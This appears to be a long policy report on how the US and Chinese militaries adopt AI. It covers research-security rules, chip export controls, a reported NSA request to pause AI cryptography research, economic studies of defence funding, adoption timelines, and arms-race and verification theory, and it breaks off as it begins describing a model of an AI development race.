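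The US lead in AI models is short compared with the time armies take to adopt them. ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon added it to GenAI.mil. If the Pentagon takes three months to install a model that is three months ahead, its staff may start using it just as the PLA can download an equal one. Dotterrer concludes that the advantage goes to whoever puts new models to use fastest. That is persuasive for general-purpose models, but less so for a radar program that depends on secret data.

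The ranking also weakens the case for stopping American companies from releasing model weights. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was about six months behind the leading closed models. The PLA would lose little if Amazon withdrew it, because a better Chinese model is already free to download. But American universities and companies that want to run a strong model on their own machines would then have to use a weaker American one or a Chinese one. The argument for restriction was stronger in 2023, when Llama was among the best models anyone could download.

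### Conditions on research grants

Congress and the Pentagon have the most control over research they pay for. A 2019 law required the Pentagon to protect its research from foreign influence and led to the 1286 list, which names foreign institutions and recruitment programmes of concern. Since January 2025, another law has banned Pentagon-funded research with institutions on that list. But the government has several other lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List for export restrictions, and the House committee found that the Pentagon allowed joint basic research with some entities on those lists.

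The committee also found that Pentagon offices did not share their risk assessments or check on grants after awarding them, even when they had told a researcher to reduce a risk. In December 2025, the Pentagon responded with plans for a shared store of risk reviews and more automated checks, according to the committee's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations*. The Pentagon also barred basic research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies. That ban covers only companies, while most of the committee's examples involve American professors working with Chinese universities.

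John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, wants to go much further. His SAFE Research Act would deny federal science money to researchers who work with institutions that are controlled by a foreign adversary and that the US government considers a security risk. It would also stop Pentagon funding for universities that partner with such institutions, so a laboratory could lose its grant because its university has an unrelated joint institute in China.

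How much a ban would harm American science depends on whom it covers. Some of the collaborations the committee cites are hard to defend. In one, the Air Force and Navy helped fund a 2025 paper on ultra-thin materials whose co-authors included researchers from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Losing such partners would do little harm. A ban that includes every university with ties to SASTIND would cut off many of China's strongest engineering departments, and China is now the United States' main foreign partner in AI research, according to Wastl. Wastl wants better tracking of research partnerships, a service that Digital Science sells, and the committee used Digital Science's data. But Wastl also warns that ending the partnerships would isolate American researchers.

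### The case for openness

Some Pentagon officials told the committee that basic research should stay open if it is neither classified nor subject to export controls. That has been the general American policy since 1985. Open publication lets other researchers find mistakes in the work and improve it, and it helps American universities attract foreign students and staff. Even Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who want limits on autonomous weapons, oppose restricting basic AI research.

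The committee replies that openness works only between countries that practise it, and that China directs its research towards state goals while restricting access to its own papers. This is a fair criticism of China, but it does not show that the United States would gain by doing the same. If Chinese researchers now produce more AI papers than Americans do, the United States might lose more than China would if both countries stopped publishing.

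Secrecy works best when few others could make the same discovery and when the discovery is useful by itself. Many AI methods meet neither condition, since rival teams often reach similar ideas within months and still need chips, data and engineers to use them. American companies have nevertheless become more secretive about their best models, mostly to protect their business. This gives the Pentagon some of the benefit of secrecy without having to restrict what universities publish.

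### Export controls and theft

Chips are much easier to restrict than ideas, because a few companies make the best ones and governments can stop shipments at the border. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It mostly leaves published information and basic research outside its export controls. In January 2025, the Biden administration also tried to introduce a rule to control the weights of the most powerful closed models, while exempting open ones, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

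McFaul and Bresnick argue that chip controls slow the Chinese companies whose models the PLA uses. Dotterrer is more doubtful, calling the controls porous and vulnerable to political change. The White House allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in December 2025, when eighteen of the world's twenty largest AI computing clusters mainly used chips of that generation. Both views may be right, since controls can slow a competitor only while a government keeps them in place. The controls also reduce American chipmakers' sales and give Chinese buyers a reason to help Huawei improve its chips.

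Stricter controls on who may use American models could reduce distillation. According to an essay in Just Security, the government has its own security interest in keeping copied abilities out of Chinese military systems. Toner supports sharing information about suspicious accounts and helping companies monitor misuse, but she warns that aggressive blocking would also shut out honest customers and could draw attention away from worse threats. Someone who steals a model's weights gets all its abilities at once. The file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, so stealing it would be difficult but not impossible.

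Her concern has some basis. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and stole details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential information, much of it about the company's AI chips. Better security would cost companies money and slow their staff down, but unlike a ban on joint research, it would not require anyone to stop publishing.

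### The request to pause cryptography research

On 3 December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their work on cryptography. Any further research was to stay within a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

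Jim VandeHei (2026) also reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption. But Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI.

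In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the two companies said that while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the government about the findings, restricted access to them and withheld their methods, but did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the government wants everyone to adopt quickly. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

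A pause in research would leave less for a spy to steal, but American researchers would also stop looking for weaknesses that someone else might find. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for more research, because people learn to trust a code by trying to break it (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). In their statement, the companies cite her view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

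Goldwasser's argument is strong against a long pause, but it is compatible with keeping the methods secret for a while. In cryptography, unlike most AI research, a safer replacement already exists, so each month of secrecy gives people time to install it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing their systems in the first half of 2027. If Chinese models are about three months behind, they might find the same weaknesses before then. They may need longer, since the American discoveries came from unreleased models. But many banks and government offices will probably also take longer than the two companies to change their systems.

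## What statistical studies show about state money and the speed of adoption

Companies that win defence money often do well afterwards, but this does not show that the money helped, because officials try to pick good companies, and good companies tend to find customers anyway. Economists cannot observe how the same companies would have done without the money. To measure its effect, they compare companies that were nearly alike until a rule or an accident gave the money to some and not to others.

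Economists have used statistics to study state funding in the form of small-business awards in the US Air Force, defence research in several rich countries, and police contracts in China. None of these studies tracks an AI system into a military unit.

### Open and narrow calls in the US Air Force

The Air Force's small-business awards traditionally begin with a call for a specific technology, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 the service added open calls, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of call over a period when both were in use.

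Both kinds of proposal go through the same review. Evaluators independently score each proposal on its technology, team and commercial prospects. The Air Force adds up the scores and funds the best proposals until the money runs out. The lowest-scoring winner and the highest-scoring loser may be almost equally good, and the budget determines the cutoff between them. If companies just above the cutoff later do much better than those just below it, the award is the likely reason. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

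The method would fail if evaluators could lift companies they favoured just above the cutoff score for an award. Howell and colleagues found no cluster of companies just above the cutoff. They also found that winners' and losers' sub-scores often overlapped: 81% of applicants had at least one sub-score that overlapped with the other group's, such as a winner with a lower team score than some loser. Their main estimates cover 2,283 companies that applied from 2017 to 2019 and had never won such an award before. They tracked all of these companies to January 2023 and gave most weight to those near the cutoff.

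| Later outcome | Effect of an open award | Effect of a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the small-business programme | +11.4 percentage points | −8.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Venture capital investment | about +12 points | none |
| At least one patent | +8.9 points | a fall, weakly significant |
| Further small-business awards | none | a large rise, weakly significant |

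The open awards achieved more than the conventional ones with less money. A first-phase open award paid about $50,000 for three months of work, while a conventional one paid $150,000 for nine months. Conventional awards seem mainly to have helped companies win more such awards. That fits an old complaint about "SBIR mills", firms that rely on these awards for income and show little interest in selling a product.

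An effect of 11.4 points is large, because only about one in six companies in the sample got such a contract. But the reported significance level implies a plausible range of roughly 2 to 21 points, so the study is much better evidence that open awards helped than of how much. The results were similar over just the first 12 or 24 months after the award, which suggests that much of the benefit came fairly quickly.

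Open calls also attracted different applicants, who were more likely to have venture backing and to come from places such as Silicon Valley. The calls might therefore have worked only because better companies applied. One test of this used 507 companies that had first applied to a conventional call and later to an open one. Among them, winning an open award raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points. The study also found that vaguer conventional calls led to more patents than specific ones. By its most cautious calculation, hidden differences between applicants could explain only about half of the gap in later contracts between open and conventional awards.

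The study defines "adoption" broadly, as any later defence contract outside the small-business programme, even one for a different technology or for more research. Aevum, which designs rockets for launch from drones, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September. Research that began in July can hardly explain a launch contract two months later. The award did not pay for the rocket, though it may have usefully introduced Aevum to the right officials.

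Anduril, a weapons start-up founded in 2017, got its first government contract through an open award in 2019. In 2024 the Air Force chose it as one of two companies to go ahead with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. However, Anduril already had venture capital and might have won government contracts without the open award.

Congress was persuaded early, and in 2022 it ordered every part of the Pentagon that makes small-business awards to hold at least one open call a year. The case for open calls in AI looks good because they had a larger effect on companies outside the defence sector, and such companies do most of the leading AI work. But a contract brings a company across only the first part of the valley of death, and the study has no data on whether any unit used what the Air Force bought.

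### Defence research and private research

Public money can also displace private money. If the Pentagon pays for research that a company would have done anyway, the total amount of research does not rise. If the government hires scarce engineers for its own projects, other research may shrink.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) looks for this effect in data on industries in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, and on individual French firms. Governments may give more research money to industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison would mislead. The study therefore uses only the funding changes predicted by changes in defence research.

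Suppose a government increases its defence research because a neighbour has become threatening. The aerospace industry usually gets a lot of this money, so its funding should rise sharply, while funding for furniture makers should barely change. These predicted changes don't depend on how well either industry is doing. If private research then grows more in aerospace than in furniture, the defence money probably caused the difference. Economists call the predicted funding an "instrumental variable", and they use it in place of actual funding, which depends partly on an industry's prospects.

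Moretti and colleagues found that government-funded defence research increased private research. When government funding rose by 10%, privately funded research in the same industry or firm rose by roughly 5%. However, a threatened government also orders more aircraft, so companies may be doing some of the extra research to win those orders. State money would still be causing that research, but through procurement more than through research grants.

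Other economists have found less benefit from defence research across the whole economy. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, classified every significant change in the research budgets of five large US agencies since the Second World War. They estimate that civilian government research returned 140% to 210%, but for military research they found "only inconclusive evidence", as they wrote in the Cobb County Courier (*Federal R&D funding boosts productivity for the whole economy*). They suggest that secrecy may delay the benefits beyond the 15 years they studied. ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank, summarizes the finding as an insignificant effect on productivity, which readers could easily mistake for proof that there is none.

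Both results can be right, because defence money may lead an aerospace company to spend more on research without making the rest of the economy noticeably more productive. Neither result is specific to AI, and the 5% estimate may not apply to it. The government is a very large customer in aerospace, whereas the leading AI companies spend far more on research than the Pentagon pays them. An extra Pentagon contract probably has more effect on what these companies adapt their models to do than on how much research they do.

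### Government data and Chinese AI companies

Governments can give companies data as well as money. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied Chinese companies that make facial recognition software. When the police hire such a company, it may be able to train its program on street video that no private firm could collect. In 2018, for example, police in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million face images. The company can sometimes reuse the video, or the program trained on it, in a product for shops.

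The researchers linked 7,837 companies to government contracts and to the software each company had registered with the state. They then combined three comparisons, a method called triple differences. They compared each company before and after its first police contract, and compared companies that had received a contract with those that had not yet received one. They also compared contracts from areas with many modern cameras per resident to contracts from areas with few. This last comparison matters most because any police contract may bring money, reputation and political contacts, but only some bring a great deal of video.

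Both groups of companies released more software after their contracts. Over three years, those with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than those with data-poor ones, a gain of 20%. They also released 2.9 more products for government customers, a gain that Beraja and colleagues put at 52%. The companies with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital, which could have explained the difference. But the two groups' output had followed the same path before the contracts, and the result held when the researchers controlled for age, capital and earlier output.

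The number of cameras is only a stand-in for data, because the researchers could not see what video each company received. They counted products but could not directly judge their quality. A program sorted the products by intended customer and matched human labels only about 72% of the time, although a stricter sorting gave similar results.

The larger limit for military questions is that the buyers were police and other public security agencies, not the PLA. The PLA could help its suppliers in the same way if it let them train on its data. Their commercial gain would depend on the data. A company that learns to follow vehicles in drone video can sell that skill to a traffic authority, but software that recognizes American submarines would have few civilian buyers. Secrecy rules would also make reuse harder. So the study supports the idea that the state can strengthen AI companies by sharing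 data, but it is only indirect evidence for military-civil fusion.

### What patents show

Patents let researchers compare many more inventions, but they provide weaker evidence of cause and effect. A patent has to list relevant earlier patents, so an invention that many later patents cite has probably influenced many inventors.

*The Diffusion of Military Technology* (Schmid, 2017) used these citations to test a common belief that military technology spreads less than civilian technology because of secrecy, export controls and unusual customers. Schmid collected about 17,700 inventions that 35 organizations had patented from 2006 to 2010. Most of the organizations were companies that work for both military and civilian markets, such as Boeing and Raytheon, which makes the comparison fairer. Of the inventions, 2,112 were military, including a way for one drone to refuel another.

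Schmid found no significant difference in citations after allowing for factors such as the breadth of each invention. The military patents received about 3% fewer citations, with a range from 11% fewer to 6% more. That range is narrow enough that a large American-style barrier between the two kinds of technology would probably have shown up. Outside the United States, the estimate was about 10% fewer, with a range from 21% fewer to 2% more, which is more compatible with a real gap.

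Schmid suggests that military research may offset the slowing effect of secrecy and export controls by producing unusually general technologies, as it did with computers and satellites. There may also be a simpler explanation. He counted citations from all later patents, so a missile patent cited only by other missile makers would score as well as one that helps a car manufacturer. The study shows that military inventions are about as influential as civilian ones, but not that they reach civilians equally often.

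The results also depend on what researchers count as military. *Civil-Military Patents and Technological Knowledge Flows into the Leading Defense Firms* (Acosta, Coronado and colleagues, 2020) examined 106,181 patent applications from 71 of the world's largest defence firms between 2002 and 2011. It classified 93.7% as civilian and 2.3% as military. Only 2.75% of the earlier patents that these firms cited had any military component. This suggests that defence firms draw mostly on civilian knowledge, but the classification relied heavily on patent codes for weapons and ammunition, which would exclude much military software. A program that finds tanks in photographs might count as civilian image processing, so the method is particularly likely to miss military AI.

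Schmid (2023), in *Technological Emergence and Military Technology Innovation*, looked for new ideas instead of citations by searching about 300,000 technical terms from military patents granted between 1980 and 2019 for those whose use had suddenly grown. Many such terms appeared from 1996 to 2008, when established contractors, nontraditional vendors, large civilian companies and individual inventors all contributed. Markedly fewer appeared in later years, when every group except the large civilian companies contributed less.

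Schmid concludes that governments should encourage a mix of suppliers. This fits the evidence on open calls, but a mix of suppliers may be a result of new ideas as well as a cause. When a field such as networking or small drones opens up, new companies have a reason to enter it. The patent data also end in 2019, before language models became important, and a start-up that sells software as a service may not patent its best work.

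In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that China had overtaken the United States in AI patents per year. They identified the patents with their own classifier, which is right about 97% of the time when it labels a patent as AI. By comparison, only about 40% of the patents that the US patent office's classifier labelled as AI were really about AI, and it missed more than 60% of those that were.

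They also found closer links between research and business in China. Private Chinese companies cite patents from universities and state bodies more than they cite one another's, while patents from American universities get most of their citations from other academic institutions. That could help China move research into products faster. But American companies can learn from a professor's paper or hire the professor's students without citing a patent, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. In AI, Chinese inventors still draw more on recent American work than Americans do on Chinese work.

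### What papers show

Counting scientific papers is an even rougher way to study military AI. In *Military Applications of Machine Learning*, Galán, Carrasco and LaTorre (2022) searched a large publication database for work up to 2021 that mentioned both "machine learning" and the military. They found 525 relevant documents. The number of publications grew rapidly after 2016.

The growth is real, but machine learning papers of all kinds multiplied in those years. The total of 525 greatly undercounts the research that armed forces use, because many of the papers most useful to them never mention the military. Galán and colleagues also had no access to military documents. Their study describes what academics openly call military machine learning, so it provides little evidence of how much state money contributed or how quickly armies used the results.

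### Two leaders and five yes-or-no scores

In a recent comparison of the United States and China, Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra, political scientists in Brazil, made the much bolder claim that government investment and military integration are "the most decisive factors" for leading in AI, according to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*. They gave each country a yes or a no on five conditions: regulation, government investment, a dynamic private sector, military integration, and dependence on foreign chips. They then used qualitative comparative analysis to work out which conditions a country needs to lead and which are enough by themselves.

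This method can be useful with a dozen or more countries, some of which succeeded and some of which did not. It reveals very little when applied to only two countries that both succeeded, because any condition they share will look necessary and any condition on which they differ will look unnecessary. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, more than 300 million people and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. If the researchers had added these to their list, all three would have passed the same test as government investment.

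Testing whether state investment makes the difference would require studying countries that fell behind. If some of them also invested heavily and brought AI into their armed forces, these conditions cannot be enough to produce a leader. If none did, the argument would be much stronger. Five yes-or-no conditions also allow 32 combinations, and two countries can represent at most two of them. With no cases for the other 30, the data cannot show what would happen to a country with a lively private sector and little military involvement.

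The yes-or-no scores make things worse. A thriving private technology sector came out as inessential, so at least one of the two leaders must have scored no. Yet private companies train China's best models, and scoring China yes for that reason would have made a dynamic private sector just as "decisive" as military integration. A scale from 0 to 10 would have made such judgments less abrupt, though it would not have solved the problem of having only two cases.

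Military integration may also be a result of AI leadership rather than its cause, because a country that already leads in AI has more of it to put into its armed forces. Even if the claim were true, it would be about which countries build the best AI, not how fast their soldiers start to use it. According to Inkstick, two cases cannot support a general rule, and the researchers want later work to include the European Union, Japan and India.

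### From a published result to regular use

None of these studies measures military adoption directly, so the best remaining evidence is a set of dates. Each row of the table below starts with the date of a well-known public result, followed by the dates of military use for the same task.

| Technology | Published result | First military trial with a known date | Regular use in the United States | Dated evidence from China |
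|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012: a deep neural network wins the ImageNet contest | 2017: Project Maven | End of 2017 for some analysts; over 100,000 Maven users by 2026 | 2020: PLA contracts for target recognition |
| Air combat | June 2016: a program called ALPHA beats a human expert in a simulator | December 2022: AI flies the X-62A | None by December 2026 | Patents on air combat algorithms, but no known date of regular use |
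| Language models | November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 2024: defence agencies begin using Claude | December 2025: GenAI.mil opens | June 2024: ChatBIT paper; March 2025: request for DeepSeek |

In the United States, image recognition took about five years to reach its first regular military users. Language models took about three years to reach a large part of the Pentagon's staff. Air combat programs took six and a half years to get from a simulator into a real jet. More than ten years after ALPHA's win, no squadron regularly uses one of these programs.

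These dates do not show that the American military is speeding up. Adopting a chatbot requires far less change than adopting a fighter that flies itself, so Horowitz's theory would predict the same order even if the Pentagon had not become any quicker.

The starting points are also partly a matter of choice. Counting language models from 2017, when researchers published the transformer, would make the lag about eight years instead of three. Galán and colleagues mention ALPHA's win over Gene Lee, an Air Force colonel who had taught air combat tactics, but ALPHA used a different technique from the program that won DARPA's contest in 2020. The air combat row therefore covers several methods applied to one task rather than the adoption of a single invention.

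### Which country adopts faster?

As of late 2026, the United States has much more documented regular military use of AI than China. More than 2 million people used GenAI.mil in a single week in September, and American forces relied on Maven during a large war. No comparable figures exist for the PLA. It is reasonable to think the American military is ahead in using software that helps staff write, search and find targets, partly because it has been fighting and had a strong reason to use whatever worked.

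A country can be ahead without adopting technology faster. Measuring the speed of adoption requires the date a technology became available and the date units began to use it regularly. For China, the date of regular use is almost never public, though the date of availability often is.

The public record on DeepSeek comes close to showing which country's military adopts AI faster, but it does not settle the question. The company released its R1 model in January 2025, and by March, only two months later, a PLA unit was asking for DeepSeek in a cyber range. If the unit had signed a contract in April with the usual deadline of three to six months, the system would have been due between July and October, before GenAI.mil opened. But American defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and the public does not know whether the Chinese supplier delivered on time, or at all. It would also be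 fairer to compare the PLA's request with a Pentagon request for proposals than with GenAI.mil, a website that already has a million users.

The PLA may well be faster at ordering small projects. Its suppliers often have less time to finish the work than the Defense Innovation Unit takes, on average, to sign an agreement. But many of these PLA orders are for modest products, while the American agreements often pay for more difficult prototypes. A short deadline is also better evidence of what the buyer hopes for than of when soldiers get something useful.

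American failures are also much easier to find than Chinese ones. Auditors report that prototypes have no buyer, journalists count the drones that Replicator failed to deliver, and court records show how the Pentagon installed Claude. China has no public equivalent of the GAO, and the PLA's own newspapers have little reason to dwell on software that officers refuse to use. An analyst who compares American audits with Chinese announcements will therefore overestimate how fast the PLA adopts AI. An analyst could just as easily underestimate it, because secret Chinese systems may be in daily use without any public trace.

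For China, the public record lacks the number of regular users, the share of contracts completed, test results, and the number and cost of projects the PLA abandoned. Some of this information may be classified in Beijing or Washington. Without it, outsiders cannot calculate an average Chinese lag, and claims that the PLA adopts AI some number of years faster or slower than the American military have no statistical basis.

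## How the mixing of civilian and military research affects an arms race

Governments have to respond to each other's military AI without knowing how much of it is in use. They can mostly see companies, universities and published research, much of which could be harmless or dangerous. Two states can end up in a costly competition this way even if neither plans to attack the other.

### Arms races and the security dilemma

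In the narrow sense, an arms race is a competition in which two or more states enlarge or improve their forces in response to one another. The standard examples are the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the American–Soviet race during the Cold War. Kot (2025) writes in an Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, that spending spiralled in both cases while neither side gained much advantage over the other.

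Arms-race stability means that rivals feel little pressure to speed up their arms programs. Even rivals with enormous arsenals can have it, as long as each believes it can keep to its present plans without falling dangerously behind. It differs from crisis stability, which depends on how tempting a first strike is during a confrontation.

The usual explanation for unstable competition is the security dilemma. *AI Technologies and International Relations* (Bode, 2024) quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis's classic definition, roughly that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Suppose a state buys air defences because it fears an attack. Its neighbour can't rule out that the defences are meant to protect an invading army, so it buys missiles. The first state then concludes that it was right to be afraid. Both governments may have wanted only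 to be left alone, but no higher authority can settle the matter.

A state can recognise a neighbour's tanks or missiles as weapons, but it has to work out whether a neighbour's AI activity is military at all. Kot calls this the dual-use security dilemma. A new language model or chip factory can trigger it, and the other state may respond with subsidies or export controls instead of weapons.

Offensive realists argue that states want as much power as they can get, and they doubt that misunderstanding contributes much to an arms race. If they are right, the United States and China already understand each other well, and better information would change little. Kot prefers the security dilemma partly because it gives policymakers something to work on, which is a good reason to study it but not evidence that it is the right explanation.

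### When limits are hardest to agree

States sometimes escape an arms race by agreeing to limits. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two properties of a technology affect the chances of such an agreement. One is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. The other is integration, or how widespread it is in the armed forces and the economy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies their work to AI.

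When the civilian and military uses of a technology look alike, inspectors have to look closely to catch cheating on an arms control agreement. If the technology is also widely used, close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An inspector would have to go inside the factory to learn which it was making, and would see the owner's commercial processes while there.

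| | Few uses | Many uses across the military and the economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: limits are easiest to agree | Warships, aircraft: limits are possible if inspectors see little |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear material: limits are possible with close inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites: states have hardly ever agreed on limits |

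Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies, and only five cases fell into the worst category. The only treaty they found in that category, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no standing inspection system. Five cases is a small sample, and Daley points out that ordinary politics also helped defeat plans to inspect biological facilities. AI was not one of the 24 because Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only support or improve other weapons, but they expect it to belong in the worst category, which seems right for most software.

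Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their numbers of long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch centres. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Engineers and generals had unintentionally made the limits easier to verify, and better satellites and a more even nuclear balance also helped the two sides agree.

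AI has no obvious equivalent of the missile silo. A copy of DeepSeek on a bank's server is the same file as a copy in a PLA headquarters. Training a leading model is easier to detect, because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity in one or more large buildings. But Daley notes that the same computing cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor checking a single training run might ask for chip inventories and network traffic, which could also reveal how quickly the country could mobilize its computers in a war. Better tools for analysing such data would help monitors catch more cheating but also let them extract more secrets.

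The military purpose of research is easier to see in some projects than in others. DARPA's AI-flown F-16 is clearly a military project, but in the joint American–Chinese paper on Markov decision processes, only the title of the Navy grant pointed to a military purpose. A project's purpose usually becomes clearer as it approaches military use, which is also when governments start to classify it. Outsiders can therefore often examine the work in detail only while its purpose is uncertain.

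### How Washington judges Chinese companies

Two countries can have the same technology but cause very different amounts of alarm. Taiwan has long dominated the production of advanced chips, which worries American officials much less than China's attempts to catch up. Alliances explain much of this difference, but Kot argues that how a country organizes its economy also matters. Foreigners find it harder to believe that a technology is purely for civilian use if the state can tell private companies what to do, or if civilian and military industries share staff, factories and technology.

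To test this idea, Kot traced American export policy towards China over seven decades. From the 1990s, the policy treated civilian and military buyers differently, which made sense only if officials could trust the description of the buyer. Under a 1996 rule, for example, American firms could sell Chinese civilian users computers of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a licence, but the limit for military users was 2,000 million.

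Chinese reforms made such trust easier. Private companies grew, and many state firms became corporations whose managers had more freedom. But some of the new corporations came out of the arms industry and used their civilian status to buy foreign technology. Western officials also expected trade to make China more liberal, which probably led them to overestimate how separate Chinese civilian firms were from the military. As late as 2020, by one estimate that Kot cites, the United States sold China $22.6 billion of goods involving controlled dual-use technology, almost 98% of it without a licence.

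Confidence had already begun to fall as Xi brought companies closer to the party and promoted military-civil fusion. In May 2019, the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organizations, had 132 Chinese entries for supporting military use in China. By March 2025 it had 712. The official reasons for listing 175 Chinese companies mention military-civil fusion.

Blacklisting companies one by one works poorly if a banned firm can reopen under another name or if officials cannot prove their case. The Pentagon removed Xiaomi, a phone maker, from its list of Chinese military companies after Xiaomi sued. In October 2022, the United States went further and restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all buyers in China.

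A cautious government might restrict sales to civilian companies broadly because it cannot tell which ones supply the military. Chinese official sources said that fewer than 3.5% of the relevant civilian companies took part in military development and production in 2016. Suppose the share is 3.5% and an American official must decide whether to allow sales to 1,000 such companies. If the official cannot tell which 35 supply the PLA, allowing all the sales would equip the PLA, while banning them all would cut off 965 companies that do no military work. American officials called the 2022 controls a narrow measure against Chinese military power, but a semiconductor expert told the New York Times that such rules would have looked like "an act of war" five years earlier.

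Beijing has good reason to see the ban from the point of view of the 965. It can respond by spending more on its own chips and directing its companies more closely, which would make them look even less independent to Washington. This security dilemma can arise without either government buying a weapon.

Kot's account is persuasive about how American officials justified the controls, but less so about what caused them. In the 1950s the United States banned all trade with China because the two countries were enemies, without trying to separate civilian buyers from military ones. In the 1980s it sold the PLA torpedoes and artillery equipment because both countries feared the Soviet Union. General hostility may therefore cause both the controls and the suspicion that every Chinese company is a military one. Kot acknowledges this problem but has no comparison that would settle it, which would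 require two periods when the countries were equally hostile but it was harder in one to tell whether Chinese companies were civilian or military.

Events since Kot finished the thesis also complicate the argument. In December 2025, the Trump administration opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, although Chinese companies had not become noticeably more independent of the state. Commercial interests and bargaining must therefore also affect how strict the controls are.

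### How American research looks from Beijing

The best direct evidence on Chinese views comes from the study *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*. It covers every article in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, 140 in total, from 1988 to 2022. Most of the authors were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics. The analysis combined a full reading of the articles, which run to more than 800,000 Chinese characters, with software counts of the most common words.

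Ninety of the articles, or 64%, mention the United States. Chinese authors wrote about it more often than about all other countries combined. They treated it as a rival, but also as a standard for measuring China's progress and a source of ideas to copy. Many described the PLA as behind the United States, and some thought it also trailed Israel and Russia in practical uses of AI. These authors were mostly worried about catching up, even as American politicians warned that China was winning.

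Publications on the subject were rare until about 2015. Then writers began to react to two American events. In late 2014, the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which aimed to keep its lead over China and Russia through new technology, including AI. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. AlphaGo was a civilian project, but the most cited of the 140 articles examines how it worked and what it could do for military decisions. Hu Xiaofeng, who co-wrote that article and is a professor at the PLA's National Defence University, warned elsewhere that with AI, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up".

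The PLA's alarm at DeepMind's research is a clear example of the dual-use problem. DeepMind could alarm the PLA without working for the Pentagon, because its methods were public and a Chinese officer could imagine their military uses. DeepSeek could just as well have alarmed American military planners.

The study does not show that fear of the United States caused China's military AI programme. Word counts measure attention, and Chinese officers may mention American practice just as often when they write about logistics or submarines. Many of the writers also had something to gain, since warning about a dangerous rival has long been a way to ask for money in both countries. Wang Li, who wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up", worked for China Electronics Technology Group, the state firm that later won more of the PLA's published AI contracts than any other.

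Li Hao and Du Yanbo wrote in 2022 that hasty reform based on a vague idea of AI could bring inefficiency and disorder to the PLA. Such doubts were rare among the 140 articles, but articles with "intelligent" and "military" in their titles are more likely to come from enthusiasts. The sample also ends before most of the effects of ChatGPT and the 2022 chip controls appeared.

American companies have since moved much closer to the military. Bego (2026), in a paper on defence investment for the think tank Chatham House, calls this trend "patriotic tech" and warns that it could increase distrust between countries and lead them to cut more of their technological ties. Bego's forecast follows the same logic as Kot's account of China. Eight American companies have put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, and several sell much the same models to the public. A Chinese official who applied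 the US government's reasoning would treat all eight as military suppliers.

Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms could have reassured such an official that American companies are independent. The government's attempt to cut the company off from every military contractor suggested the opposite. Chinese strategists may have formed their views before either event. According to Kot, they have long regarded the American combination of private companies, universities and defence money as both a threat and a model, and military-civil fusion borrows from it.

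### A model of a race

Fear of falling behind can also make competitors less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this idea into a small mathematical model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. It has three main quantities:

- **Capability range, m.** Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and m, which the original paper writes as μ. If m is large, skill mostly decides the race. If m is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.
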